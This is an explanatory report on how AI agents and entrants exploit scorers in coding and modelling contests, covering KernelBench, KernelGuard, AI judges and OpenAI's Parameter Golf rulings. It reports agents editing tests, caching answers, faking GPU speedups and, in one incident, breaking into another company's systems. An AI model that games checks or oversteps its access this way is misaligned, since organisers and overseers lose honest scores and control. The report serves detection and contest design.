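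The wording of prompts also matters during training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit their training tasks became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable reduced this wider misconduct. According to Rogero, a model with permission is following instructions when it uses an exploit, so rewarding the exploit does not train it to disobey. Rogero adds that the method has known gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works. The finding is useful to companies that train models, but it gives contest organisers no reason to permit exploits.

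### Giving agents a way to report a fault

An agent that finds a broken test often has no obvious option except to exploit it or fail the task. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether giving agents a way to report the fault would help. She gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. Each model attempted each problem five times under each set of instructions, for a total of 360 attempts per set.

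Gomez varied whether the agents had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or submitting memorised answers in place of a solution, and whether they had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority. She also tried a brief instruction against exploits, without the policy or the tool.

| What the agent received | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% |
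| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped using exploits, while the other two, both Gemini models, still used some. The agents solved about as many problems as before, at about the same cost. Their reports were also useful to whoever maintained the tests, since 153 of 154 correctly identified the defect.

Agents mostly didn't report such knowledge unless they had a place to report it. Across the experiment, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 attempts, but did so in their submitted answers in only 213.

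Results elsewhere may not be quite as good. Gomez left out six models whose exploit rate was already below 8%, so the averages describe agents with a known tendency to exploit. The prompt that introduced the tool also described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", and that wording may explain some of the improvement. She counted any edit to the tests as an exploit, even though the agent's solution was correct in 70 of the 95 cases where it edited them. In those 70 cases the agents broke a rule, but their solutions could still have supported a purpose claim.

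Earlier experiments that let agents give up on a task had mixed results. When Zhong and colleagues let agents abandon an impossible software repair and ask for human help, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip a data-entry task whose instructions were missing, fabricated answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still fabricated them 7% of the time. A similar option worked less well on programming problems.

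The lack of such an option may have contributed to a serious incident in July 2026. During an internal security test at OpenAI, agents were given some tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for ways around them and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gomez notes that OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing problems.

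### Two weeks on the NanoGPT speedrun

Agents in a real contest may work for days, which gives them more time to lose track of an instruction. In spring 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents, OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (using Opus 4.7), on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by the agents over two weeks. Both agents worked on a track that counts training steps, and Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

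Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but sometimes because the agents had broken the speedrun's rules, focused too much on one method or needed restarting. Prime Intellect does not say how many interventions were for broken rules, so readers cannot calculate a compliance rate from its account.

It does describe one clarification that "mattered a lot", which concerned the agents' aim rather than a prohibition. They were supposed to keep improving on each new record, not just get below 3,500 steps. That instruction had been in their rules file from the start, but they didn't pick it up until staff repeated it.

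Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for directions, although the file told it to work without supervision. It sat idle for about 22 hours of its first session, while Codex, with the same file, hardly stopped. Putting a rule in a file therefore does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. An agent that works for days also has to condense its record of earlier work, and may lose a limit it read on the first day.

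### Wording the instructions

METR's prompts and BaitBench both suggest that stating the purpose is not enough to secure compliance. Organisers should still state it, but they also need to tell the agent what to do when it conflicts with the score. For example, the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt told the agent to stop and explain.

Examples work best when they name a specific action. "Do not open the test files" leaves an agent little to interpret, while recognising "overlap between sources" requires it to investigate its own method. Prasad and colleagues ran a small preliminary trial in which agents trained a language model to do well on a benchmark. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with explicit prohibitions, such as a ban on training with the test data, and in four of the five runs without them. The runs also differed in length and in the model trained, so this is only suggestive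 evidence that specific bans help.

An agent may still read a specific ban as narrowly as GLM-5.2 did, so forbidding use of the information in a file is safer than forbidding the agent to read the file. Paired examples like AlgoPerf's, with one permitted technique and a similar forbidden one, might help an agent generalise, but none of these experiments tested them.

The evidence is better for giving agents a reporting route, especially alongside a written policy. This is harder to arrange in a contest than in Gomez's experiment, because an entrant who reports a loophole gives up an advantage over rivals. Organisers could offset this by publicly crediting the first report or paying for it. They also need to check each report. Gomez cites research in which badly behaved agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. Her own agents worked alone, so they had no reason to do this.

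Organisers also do not control the prompt, as the researchers did in all these experiments. They can publish a short text and require entrants to give it to their agents, repeating it whenever a session restarts. For the sorting contest, it might read:

> Write a program that sorts any list of numbers quickly, including lists unlike the samples. Do not rely on a pattern in the samples unless the program stays fast without it. Discard any change that breaks this rule, even if it improves the score. If you find a fault in the scorer or the test lists, do not exploit it. Describe it in the report file and tell your operator.

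Organisers can test a draft of the rules before the contest opens by planting a known exploit in a practice version and counting how often several agents use it. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs, a little over a dollar each. At that rate, comparing two drafts with 100 runs each would cost about $225 if the tasks were similar in size.

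## Checking entries with automatic rules, AI judges and human review

Some entrants and agents will submit exploits however carefully organisers word the rules, and someone has to find them among the honest entries. Contests to write the fastest GPU kernel show how hard this can be. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models, and a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to run, so chip makers pay well for them. First prize in AMD's 2026 contest, the *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon*, was $350,000.

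Many of these contests run on KernelBot, an open-source platform from GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers. *KernelBot*, a 2025 paper about the platform, reports that its first two contests drew more than 25,000 entries. Three later contests sponsored by AMD drew 182,798 entries in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day, which is more than any panel of experts could read.

### Why kernels are hard to police

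The scorer in a kernel contest checks that an entry's answers are correct and measures how long the entry takes to run. Entrants on KernelBot can read the code that does both, and an entry may run inside the same program as the code that times it.

GPUs round their arithmetic, so two correct kernels rarely agree to the last digit, and the scorer accepts any answer within a set tolerance. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes how this check failed at a start-up whose agent writes kernels. One kernel seemed to run 104 times as fast as the standard version, but it had requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip had and was computing garbage. The correct answers were lists of 16,384 probabilities, typically around 0.00006 each. The scorer allowed errors of 0.001, so almost any list of tiny numbers passed.

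Wafer's staff caught the fault because the speed looked too high. It implied about 1.7 quadrillion operations a second, roughly ten times the chip's peak for that kind of arithmetic. Wafer's figure of 1,000 times appears to be a mistake. Nothing suggests the agent intended to cheat.

GPU work is hard to time accurately because the main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a clock that stops too early misses part of the work. Stricter timing can prevent this but may distort the result. In the discussion of nataliakokoromyti's proposed fix, *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, another GPU MODE contributor tried the strict method on a legitimate kernel. The measured time rose from about 23 microseconds to 266, so most of it would have been overhead from the checks. A lighter check for one specific sign of cheating raised the time to only about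 27 microseconds.

Reading the code is slow too. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon whose agents wrote kernels with a median length of about 7,000 lines, faster than a person could audit them. The system also found exploits by itself during its search, and the team had to add new checks before submitting anything.

### Sakana AI and KernelBench

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that turns ordinary machine-learning code into kernels for Nvidia's chips. It claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the original code. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains, and Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels with spotting the reason, which the automatic checks had missed. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance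 Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted the system had found a "memory exploit" in the scorer, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Sakana had tested its kernels on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark that scores AI-written kernels by their speedup over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter scorer.

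Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, lists four common kinds of exploit:

- The entry calls existing library routines and contains no new kernel.
- The entry contains a new kernel but never uses it.
- The entry does no work, and the scorer mistakes leftover data in memory for its answer.
- Some of the work happens where the clock does not measure it.

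Whether the first two are exploits depends on the competition's stated purpose. If a high score is meant to show that a model can write kernels, calling a library defeats that purpose. If the goal is to find the fastest way to multiply two matrices, a well-chosen library call may be the best entry.

Some of the benchmark's tasks were also faulty. In one, the order of operations produced all 1s for any input, so a kernel that just returned 1s would have been correct. The lab repaired tasks like this, which was fairer than blaming a model for using the shortcut.

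The lab also recommends comparing each result with the hardware's physical limits. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion of these a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the longer time sets the limit, and a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds almost certainly means something is wrong.

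The calculation assumes the standard way of multiplying matrices, but mathematicians know methods that need fewer operations. A breach of the limit is therefore a very strong reason to investigate, but it does not prove an exploit. The limit also misses false timings that are only moderately too fast. If the best honest kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, an exploit that reports 0.15 will pass.

Nvidia has built such limits into a benchmark's scores. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, compare a kernel's time t with a baseline time b and the hardware limit h:

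score = (b − h) / ((t − h) + (b − h)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and one that reaches the limit scores 1, so a score above 1 stands out. When Lin and colleagues ran their own agent on the problems, their checks still flagged 14.5% of its submissions as exploits.

The Stanford lab found that after it fixed exploits, new ones kept appearing that were often harder to detect. It advises inspecting high-scoring kernels carefully even when they pass every automatic check.

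### KernelGuard's three layers

KernelGuard, a system for checking entries to KernelBot's contests, combines fixed rules, hardware limits and an AI judge. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues presented it in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

The fixed rules are "static", meaning a program searches an entry's code without running it. Experts wrote the first rules from exploits they already knew. These checks cost almost nothing to run and give identical code the same answer every time, but they rely on how an exploit's code is written.

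A GPU MODE contest in July 2026 shows how hard it is to write a static rule that catches an exploit without rejecting honest entries. The task was eigendecomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts. One entry took first place in 1.2 milliseconds, against 7.1 for the runner-up. Twinkle, the AI agent that wrote it, explained in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* that the entry had saved answers before the clock started and returned them during the timed runs. GPU MODE's ranking no longer includes the entry. Twinkle's best honest version took 29.9 milliseconds, but it also kept empty working memory between runs to avoid requesting it each time. A static rule against keeping data between runs would reject both versions, and a narrower rule might miss the exploit if its author wrote it differently.

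KernelGuard's second layer compares an entry's time with a hardware limit. The limits are conservative, so they catch only physically impossible results. Because they do not depend on how the code looks, they are useful against previously unseen exploits.

The third layer is a language model with access to tools, which looks for ways an entry might be cheating. When the model identifies an exploit with high confidence, KernelGuard turns the finding into a new fixed rule. This follows Kaplow's argument for writing a rule when the same question must be decided many times. The model investigates an exploit once, and the rule then catches later copies using much less computation.

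If a finding is mistaken, the rule based on it will reject every honest entry with the same pattern. Organisers should therefore test each new rule on entries that people have judged honest before putting it into use. The documentation for SinatrasC's *KernelGuard* describes an audit mode that compares the rules with manually reviewed cases, and a strict setting that catches more exploits and is intended for review. Such settings normally flag more honest entries too, so they are better for choosing entries to review than for rejecting entries automatically.

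### What the fall in exploits shows

Exploits made up 3.45% of entries (4,889 of 141,800) before the organisers added KernelGuard and 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. Both periods fall within the same 32 days and three AMD contests.

Chance does not explain a fall this large, since the earlier rate would have produced about 1,410 exploits in the second period. But KernelGuard may also have changed what the organisers could count. Rejecting known exploits gives entrants a reason to switch to ones that nobody detects, and an exploit that no checker or reviewer recognises is counted as an honest entry. The measured rate therefore falls whether entrants stop cheating or switch to undetected exploits.

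The figures count entries, not entrants, and one agent in a loop can submit a thousand variants of the same exploit, so a few entrants who stopped or changed tactics could account for much of the fall. The comparison also has no control group, and entrants may behave differently early in a contest, when they are still exploring the scorer, than in its last week.

The result is still good evidence that KernelGuard suppressed exploits it could recognise, which are also the easiest for other entrants to copy. It is weaker evidence about the total number of exploits.

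Organisers who want a better estimate could run the final version of their checker on entries from both periods, so that the same definition applies throughout. They could also ask experts to judge a random sample from each period without telling them the dates or the checker's verdicts. The samples have to be large. If experts find no exploits among 300 entries that passed the checker, the true rate among such entries could still be nearly 1%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.37%, they would need to find none in about 800.

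### How often a flag is right

Several groups have found AI judges useful. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting exploits in programming tasks against human review. The AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. This is encouraging, but most disputes in contests are about ambiguous cases.

Shetty and Jain (2025) built a judge for GSO, a benchmark in which AI models speed up existing software. Once a change passes the tests, their system gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the tests, the model's change, an expert's change and a short list of criteria. It runs GPT-5 several times and takes the majority verdict. They refined the criteria by checking hundreds of the judge's findings by hand. On average, 18% of the models' attempts were exploits that had passed the correctness tests.

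Even a good judge can be wrong in most of its flags if exploits are rare. The following example is purely illustrative, and its error rates do not describe KernelGuard. Suppose a judge catches 95% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest entries. The table applies it to 10,000 entries at each of the two rates from KernelBot:

| | 3.45% are exploits | 0.37% are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 345 | 37 |
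| Exploits the judge flags | 328 | 35 |
| Honest entries the judge flags | 193 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 15% |

In symbols, if p is the share of entries that are exploits, s the share of exploits the judge catches and f the share of honest entries it flags, then

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has far fewer exploits and almost the same number of honest entries. About six of every seven entrants flagged there have done nothing wrong, so automatic rejection can become less fair when enforcement succeeds in reducing exploits. For nine in ten flags to be correct at this lower exploit rate, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 2,550 honest entries.

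This judge would raise about 960 flags among 40,998 entries. If organisers sent every flag to a person, one expert would need about 24 working weeks to review them at an hour each.

Concentrating on entries that could affect a prize or a record is more practical. Exploits are probably more common among these entries, since they are meant to raise the score. If 30% of the leading entries were exploits, about 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct. The judge would still miss one exploit in 20, so a person should also examine prospective winners that it has not flagged.

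A second opinion helps if it can catch the first judge's mistakes. If a second judge had the same error rates but made its errors independently, a flag from both would be right about 89% of the time at the lower rate, compared with 15% for a flag from one. Asking the same model again helps much less, because it may misunderstand the code in the same way each time. A better check is an experiment, such as running the entry on new inputs to see whether it is still fast.

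Automated checks also wrongly flag real entrants. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, an entrant in METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge describes adding a standard performance setting to a kernel. The AI reviewer called the code legitimate and reported no evidence of an exploit, but the system labelled it reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard. Anyone who compared the explanation with the verdict would have seen that they disagreed.

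### Whether to publish the checks

Honest entrants can more easily avoid being wrongly flagged if they can test their entries in advance. The *leaderboard integrity update* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands, promises to release the benchmark's AI judge for this reason. But someone with the full checker could have an agent revise an exploit until it passed. *CANN Bench* (2026), a kernel benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, publishes the principles behind its defences but withholds the details of what triggers them.

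Organisers should publish the rules, the kinds of evidence they use and any static check that can reject an entry automatically. They can keep secret the test inputs and the details of checks that only send an entry for review. But if they reject an entry, they should disclose the evidence for that decision, even if it reveals how a check works.

### An order of checks

Cheap checks should come first, and the power to reject an entry should depend on how reliable each check is.

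1. Remove the opportunity. Run the entry separately from the scorer where possible, and give it new inputs for every timed run. Twinkle recommends new inputs because an entry can hide saved answers in too many places for a search of its code to find them all.

2. Apply the static rules. Reject automatically only for a pattern that the written rules clearly forbid and that honest entries do not need. Hold anything less certain for review. KernelBench's code checker, which simonguozirui (2025), in *Static Kernel Code Checker*, introduced, similarly separates strictly prohibited patterns from possible exploits, and warns that it cannot replace checks made while the code runs.

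3. Compare the time with the hardware limit, and repeat the run. Hold an impossible result until someone explains it.

4. Give the AI judge the entries on hold and everything near the top of the leaderboard. Require it to identify the lines responsible and propose an experiment that would prove it wrong.

5. Have an expert run that experiment and decide. The expert does not have to read all 7,000 lines to test a specific accusation. OpenAI used a triage bot in Parameter Golf, while ARC, a research organisation, used manual validation in its White-Box Estimation Challenge.

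6. Review a small random sample of entries that passed, to find out what the other checks miss.

If the expert rejects a leading entry, the next one needs the same scrutiny before it takes first place. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used this method on Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the review started with the fastest kernel marked correct and moved down the list until it found one that neither gamed the test nor simply called PyTorch.

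### Evidence, penalties and appeals

To let a later reviewer repeat the decision, organisers should keep the exact code submitted, the version of the scorer, the inputs, the time of every run, and the hardware and software used. Even a software version can matter. Wafer's faulty kernel, for example, ran on one version of AMD's software and crashed immediately on the next. For an AI judge, organisers should keep the model's version, its instructions and all its verdicts, including minority verdicts. Terminal-Bench also requires a step-by-step record of the agent's work for every task it passes, which can show where an answer came from.

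Removing a score requires different evidence from punishing someone. Terminal-Bench gives an agent zero for a task if it exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online. It removes the whole submission if the submitter altered the benchmark or supplied answers, and then decides case by case whether the organisation may return. One company said it had uploaded the test files by accident. Terminal-Bench took down the submission but invited the company to resubmit. This seems right, because the score was invalid whatever the explanation, but a permanent ban would have required evidence of intent.

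Contests often have few rules for appeals. Nvidia ran a kernel contest with GPU MODE from November 2025 to February 2026, and the official rules made the judges' decisions final, let Nvidia disqualify entrants at its sole discretion, and gave entrants no procedure for contesting a disqualification. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, lets submitters challenge its judge's findings. An appeal needs a deadline and a reviewer who did not make the original decision, and organisers should hold the prize until the appeal is decided.

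A rejected entrant needs the same reasons that a published ruling gives. The notice should also explain whether the organisers are accusing the entrant of misconduct, whether a corrected entry is welcome and how to appeal. For an invented entry similar to Twinkle's, it might read:

> We have removed entry 212 from the ranking under rule 4, which requires an entry to compute its answers during the timed run. Lines 80 to 95 return answers saved earlier. When we used new matrices in every run, the entry's time rose from 1.2 to 30 milliseconds. We have attached the inputs and timings so that you can repeat the test. We have not found that you did this deliberately, and you may submit a corrected version before the contest closes. If you think we are wrong, you have seven days to reply. Someone who took no part in this decision will run the test again and send you a written answer within a week.

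## How OpenAI's Parameter Golf ruled on disputed techniques

OpenAI's Parameter Golf ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants built small language models to predict text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The limits were 16 million bytes and ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips. Entrants submitted their work as pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes to shared code that anyone can read and comment on. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) later collected 2,037 of these pull requests for their paper *Parameter Golf*.

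OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244, and lower was better. The best accepted entry scored 1.0565. During the contest, some entrants claimed scores of 0.1 or lower using techniques that the rules did not name. The organisers had to decide which of these techniques made a model better at predicting text.

### What the score measures

The scorer reported bits per byte. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that does come next had probability p, the model pays −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The score is the total cost divided by the length of the text:

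bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_T) / B

Here p_t is the probability the model gave to the t-th token, T is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. The baseline's tokens covered about 2.4 bytes each, so its score is about 2.9 bits per token. A model that always gave the right token a 13% chance would get about the same score.

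The score also corresponds to the size of a real compressed file, because arithmetic coding can store the text in almost exactly the number of bits the formula gives. A receiver with the same model rebuilds each prediction from the text decoded so far and uses it to decode the next token. Parameter Golf was therefore close to Matt Mahoney's compression benchmark, except that it capped the program's size, whereas Mahoney adds that size to the score. Parameter Golf's purpose claim was roughly that a lower score shows a better way to predict unfamiliar text within the limits on size and training time.

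All this assumes that the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to 1. Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, and a program assigns a probability of 0.9 to whichever one turns out to be correct. The reported loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. But the program would have assigned 0.9 to any of the four, so the four values sum to 3.6. Dividing each by 3.6 (normalising) gives 0.25. The actual loss is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits, the same as assigning equal probability to every token.

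No receiver could reliably decode a hundred-token text from 15 bits, because 15 bits can distinguish only about 33,000 texts and a hundred tokens from this vocabulary can form 2²⁰⁰. The same counting argument protected the $5,000 that Mike Goldman offered to anyone who could compress random data.

### Hashed n-gram caches

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram cache records which tokens have followed which phrases earlier in the text and predicts the same tokens when those phrases recur. This suits web pages, which are repetitive. *Record* (RoyiRa, 2026) targeted cookie banners, navigation menus and legal text. (Entrants put "Record" at the head of a pull request when they thought they had set a record.) The cache starts empty and fills up during scoring, so only its code counts toward the limit of 16 million bytes.

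The disputed caches worked roughly like this:

1. After scoring a stretch of text, the program takes each short phrase in it and applies a hash function, which turns the phrase into a slot number in a table. It adds 1 to the count in that slot.
2. It hashes the phrase together with the token that followed it, and adds 1 to a slot in a second table.
3. To score a new token, it looks up the count for the phrase just before it and the count for that phrase plus the correct token. The second count divided by the first is the cache's estimate.
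4. If it has no count for a long phrase, it tries a shorter one.
5. It mixes the estimate with the neural network's own probability, usually giving the cache more weight where the network is unsure.

The problem arises when different phrases share a slot. RoyiRa's cache had about 4 million slots per table and pooled the text from eight processors. The log for a similar entry, *0.8128 BPB* (shinegami-2002, 2026), shows 7.75 million scored tokens, apparently on one of eight processors, so the total would be about 62 million. An average slot in a table like RoyiRa's would then hold about 15 counts by the end of the text.

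Most long phrases occur only once or twice, so nearly all of those counts come from unrelated phrases. The slot for the phrase holds a count of about 15, and so does the slot for the phrase plus any token, so the cache's estimate is close to 1 for whichever token is correct, much as in the four-token example. This is a rough calculation, but it explains why pooling more text into the same tables could produce such good scores. The programs did not detect the problem because they calculated the estimate only for the correct token and never added up the estimates for all the tokens.

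On 23 March, the best score that OpenAI would later accept was 1.1194. Within days, RoyiRa, shinegami-2002 and others claimed far lower scores. The others included aamodbhatt (2026), in *Record*, and Idan3011 (2026), who described the cache in that entry as normalised.

| Entry | Score without the cache | Claimed score |
|---|---|---|
| shinegami-2002 | 1.1218 | 0.8128 |
| Idan3011 | 1.1478 | 0.3922 |
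| aamodbhatt | 1.1595 | 0.1181 |
| RoyiRa | 1.1271 | 0.1003 |

By 27 March, another participant's notes listed a claimed score of 0.0274 bits per byte. At that rate, a gigabyte of text would compress to about 3.4 megabytes, compared with about 153 megabytes for OpenAI's baseline.

The participant AnirudhRahul reran Idan3011's entry, dividing by the total for the whole vocabulary. The score went from 0.3922 to 1.5134, worse than the network's score without the cache. Idan3011 closed the pull request the same day. This was only one entry, and a better cache might have helped a little, but the result of the causation test is very clear, because correcting the arithmetic removed the whole gain.

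### The ruling of 27 March

An OpenAI organiser, valerio-oai, disallowed hashed n-gram caches on 27 March in a comment on an entry that claimed a score of 0.6683. In a comment on RoyiRa's entry, the organiser explained that the caches "do not renormalize correctly" and "look ahead to the target token to mix probabilities", which leaks the text used for scoring.

The second reason concerns step 5. Paudel and Sheshappanavar give the formula for an honest mixture:

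P_mix = λ P_neural + (1 − λ) P_ngram

The mixture sums to 1 if both sets of probabilities do and λ is the same for every candidate token. A program breaks this condition if it chooses λ by checking whether the cache has seen the correct token. Suppose the network gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the cache has seen only A. If A is correct, the program gives the cache 90% of the weight and reports 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. If B is correct, it ignores the cache and reports 0.5. The two sum to 1.45 because the cache raises the reported probability when it is right but does not lower it when it is wrong.

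RoyiRa may well have believed that the entry was legitimate. The entry's compliance table marked every line "Pass", including the line for scoring each token exactly once. But the table had no line for whether the probabilities summed to 1.

The organisers allowed some uses of n-grams. CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, which reproduces the final leaderboard, describes the winning entry as using a "token-only" n-gram. A program can legitimately use an n-gram to raise the probability of a likely token if it lowers the probabilities of the other tokens so that they all still sum to 1.

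### Learning from text already scored

Another question was whether a model could keep learning during scoring. OpenAI's retrospective, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, highlights an early entry by samacqua that did this legitimately. The program divided each document into chunks and scored the first chunk with the model as submitted. It then trained a small set of extra weights on that chunk, used the adjusted model to score the second, and so on. It discarded the adjustments at the end of each document. The entry scored 1.1928 on the contest's second day.

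OpenAI considered this "score-first" method valid, though it said the method needed careful review. A receiver could run the same training, since it decodes the first chunk before it needs predictions for the second. This answers the objection that the model scoring the last chunk is no longer the one the entrant submitted. A small program that learns as it reads really does predict text better, so the method supports the purpose claim.

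aamodbhatt's entry took this further. The program scored the text once, filling an n-gram cache as it went. The early chunks had done badly because the cache was nearly empty at that point, so the program went back and scored them again with a fuller one. aamodbhatt wrote that this kept to the score-first rule, which was true of the first pass. valerio-oai closed the entry because "on the second pass you're evaling tokens you've trained on in the first".

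That reason is correct, but it probably does not explain most of the score. RoyiRa reported a single pass and still claimed a lower score, so the cache's arithmetic was the larger fault. Organisers who find two faults in an entry should name both, because an entrant who read only the ruling on aamodbhatt's entry might have removed the second pass and resubmitted the same broken cache.

Participants condensed the principles into four validity conditions, which circulated in the contest's discussion threads, including a guide in issue 1017. The entrant resouer (2026), in *Record*, credits them to a participant called NoesisGenesis:

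1. Each prediction depends only on the submitted files and the text before it.
2. The program gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and they sum to 1.
3. It scores a token before learning anything from it.
4. It goes through the text once, from beginning to end.

All four follow from asking whether a receiver could decode the text. The receiver does not have the later text, needs a complete set of probabilities to decode anything, and cannot learn from a token before decoding it. A second pass is no use because the receiver must already have decoded the text in the first. Organisers could have published that question before the contest, and entrants could have applied it to techniques nobody had thought of yet.

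### The dispute over SLOT

After the cache ruling, many entrants turned to a technique called SLOT. Maio, in *Return to the Competition*, expands the acronym as "Scored-position Learned Output Tuning", while Paudel and Sheshappanavar expand it as "Sequence-Local Online Training".

SLOT leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a small adjustable correction to its output. In Maio's version, the correction consisted of 1,536 numbers. For each window of text, the program adjusted those numbers step by step to make the window's last 96 tokens more probable, and then scored the same 96 tokens. The longer it spent adjusting, the better it did:

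| Adjustment steps per window | Claimed score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9462 |
| 24 | 0.8637 |
| 48 | 0.7406 |
| 64 (one run) | 0.6633 |

Maio also changed other settings between the first two rows, so the extra steps do not account for all of that improvement. But his best entry with neither SLOT nor an n-gram cache used the same network design and scored 1.1229.

SLOT's probabilities sum to 1, so the organisers' first objection to the caches does not apply here. But the correction depends on the answers, so a receiver could not work it out from the earlier text and the sender would have to transmit it. The 96 tokens covered about 230 bytes of text. Even at one bit for each of the 1,536 numbers, the correction would add about 6.7 bits per byte, more than five times the baseline's score. A cleverer encoding would take less space, but the scorer did not count the correction at all. Patrick Craig's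 file lengths had gone uncounted in the same way.

A participant called andrewbaggio1 demonstrated the leak with a "flip test", which changes one token of the text being scored and checks whether predictions at other positions change when they should not. SLOT failed the test every time, while the comparison method never did. andrewbaggio1 later finished third in the contest with an entry that used score-first training.

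resouer had claimed 0.9300 with SLOT, in an earlier *Record* (resouer, 2026). On 5 April resouer closed that entry because of the flip test and pointed to a replacement that claimed 1.0046. The replacement used "causal" SLOT, which tunes the correction only on text that the program has already scored. Its description went through the four validity conditions one by one, and the entrant dexhunter called it the clearest explanation of causal SLOT's legality so far.

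The code did not match the description. Another participant, ClassicLarry, asked a coding agent whether the code used the answers. The agent found that the program trained the network on the validation text six times before scoring began. resouer closed this entry on 5 April too, and acknowledged a second leak. The program processed 32 overlapping windows together with one shared correction, so later windows were tuning the correction on tokens that earlier windows were still scoring. resouer said that giving each window its own correction removed most of the gain.

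The benefit of a genuinely causal version is therefore uncertain. Maio reported that it improved his score by 0.017, but his figures are 1.1775 with it and 1.1602 without, which would mean it made the score worse. One participant noted a gain of about 0.013 in somebody else's entry. That would be useful in a close contest but is tiny compared with the gains from standard SLOT.

Entrants asked the organisers in issue 1336 whether causal SLOT was legal. On 11 April a community reviewer, MatoTeziTanka, still listed at least six standard SLOT entries as on hold pending an answer. The organisers appear never to have published a ruling on SLOT by name. The dispute ended in practice when the leading entrants withdrew and the organisers left the technique off the leaderboard. SLOT does not appear in any of the 48 rows that CodeSOTA reproduces.

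The organisers had arguably already ruled out standard SLOT. On 27 March valerio-oai had written that training during scoring was valid only if the program scored each token before training on it, and standard SLOT trains on each token first. An entrant might have thought that this rule covered only changes to the network's own weights, which SLOT does not change, and the organisers could have corrected that in one sentence. Causal SLOT was a harder question because, if implemented properly, it looks much like the score-first training that OpenAI accepted, and entrants who had spent resources developing it deserved an answer.

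### What entrants could reasonably have expected

Maio calls the ruling of 27 March "the rug pull". That morning he had published an article about an n-gram entry that scored 0.9642, his first below 1.0. By the evening the organisers had disallowed the technique. He quotes the phrase "evaluation methods are unrestricted" from the rules, and the organisers had encouraged aggressive methods in the FAQ.

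OpenAI had also accepted large gains that came from evaluation alone. The baseline's scorer cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so tokens near the start of a block had almost no context. An entry on 19 March moved a window through the text 64 tokens at a time, giving each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, this improved the score by 0.032 without changing the model. Entrants who had seen this succeed had good reason to look for more gains in evaluation.

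Entrants could learn little from the leaderboard, which Maio says had not changed between 19 and 27 March. Even after reaching what looked like first place with SLOT, he wrote that entrants did not know which entries the organisers would declare illegal. He was paying for some of his computing time, so a wrong guess could be expensive.

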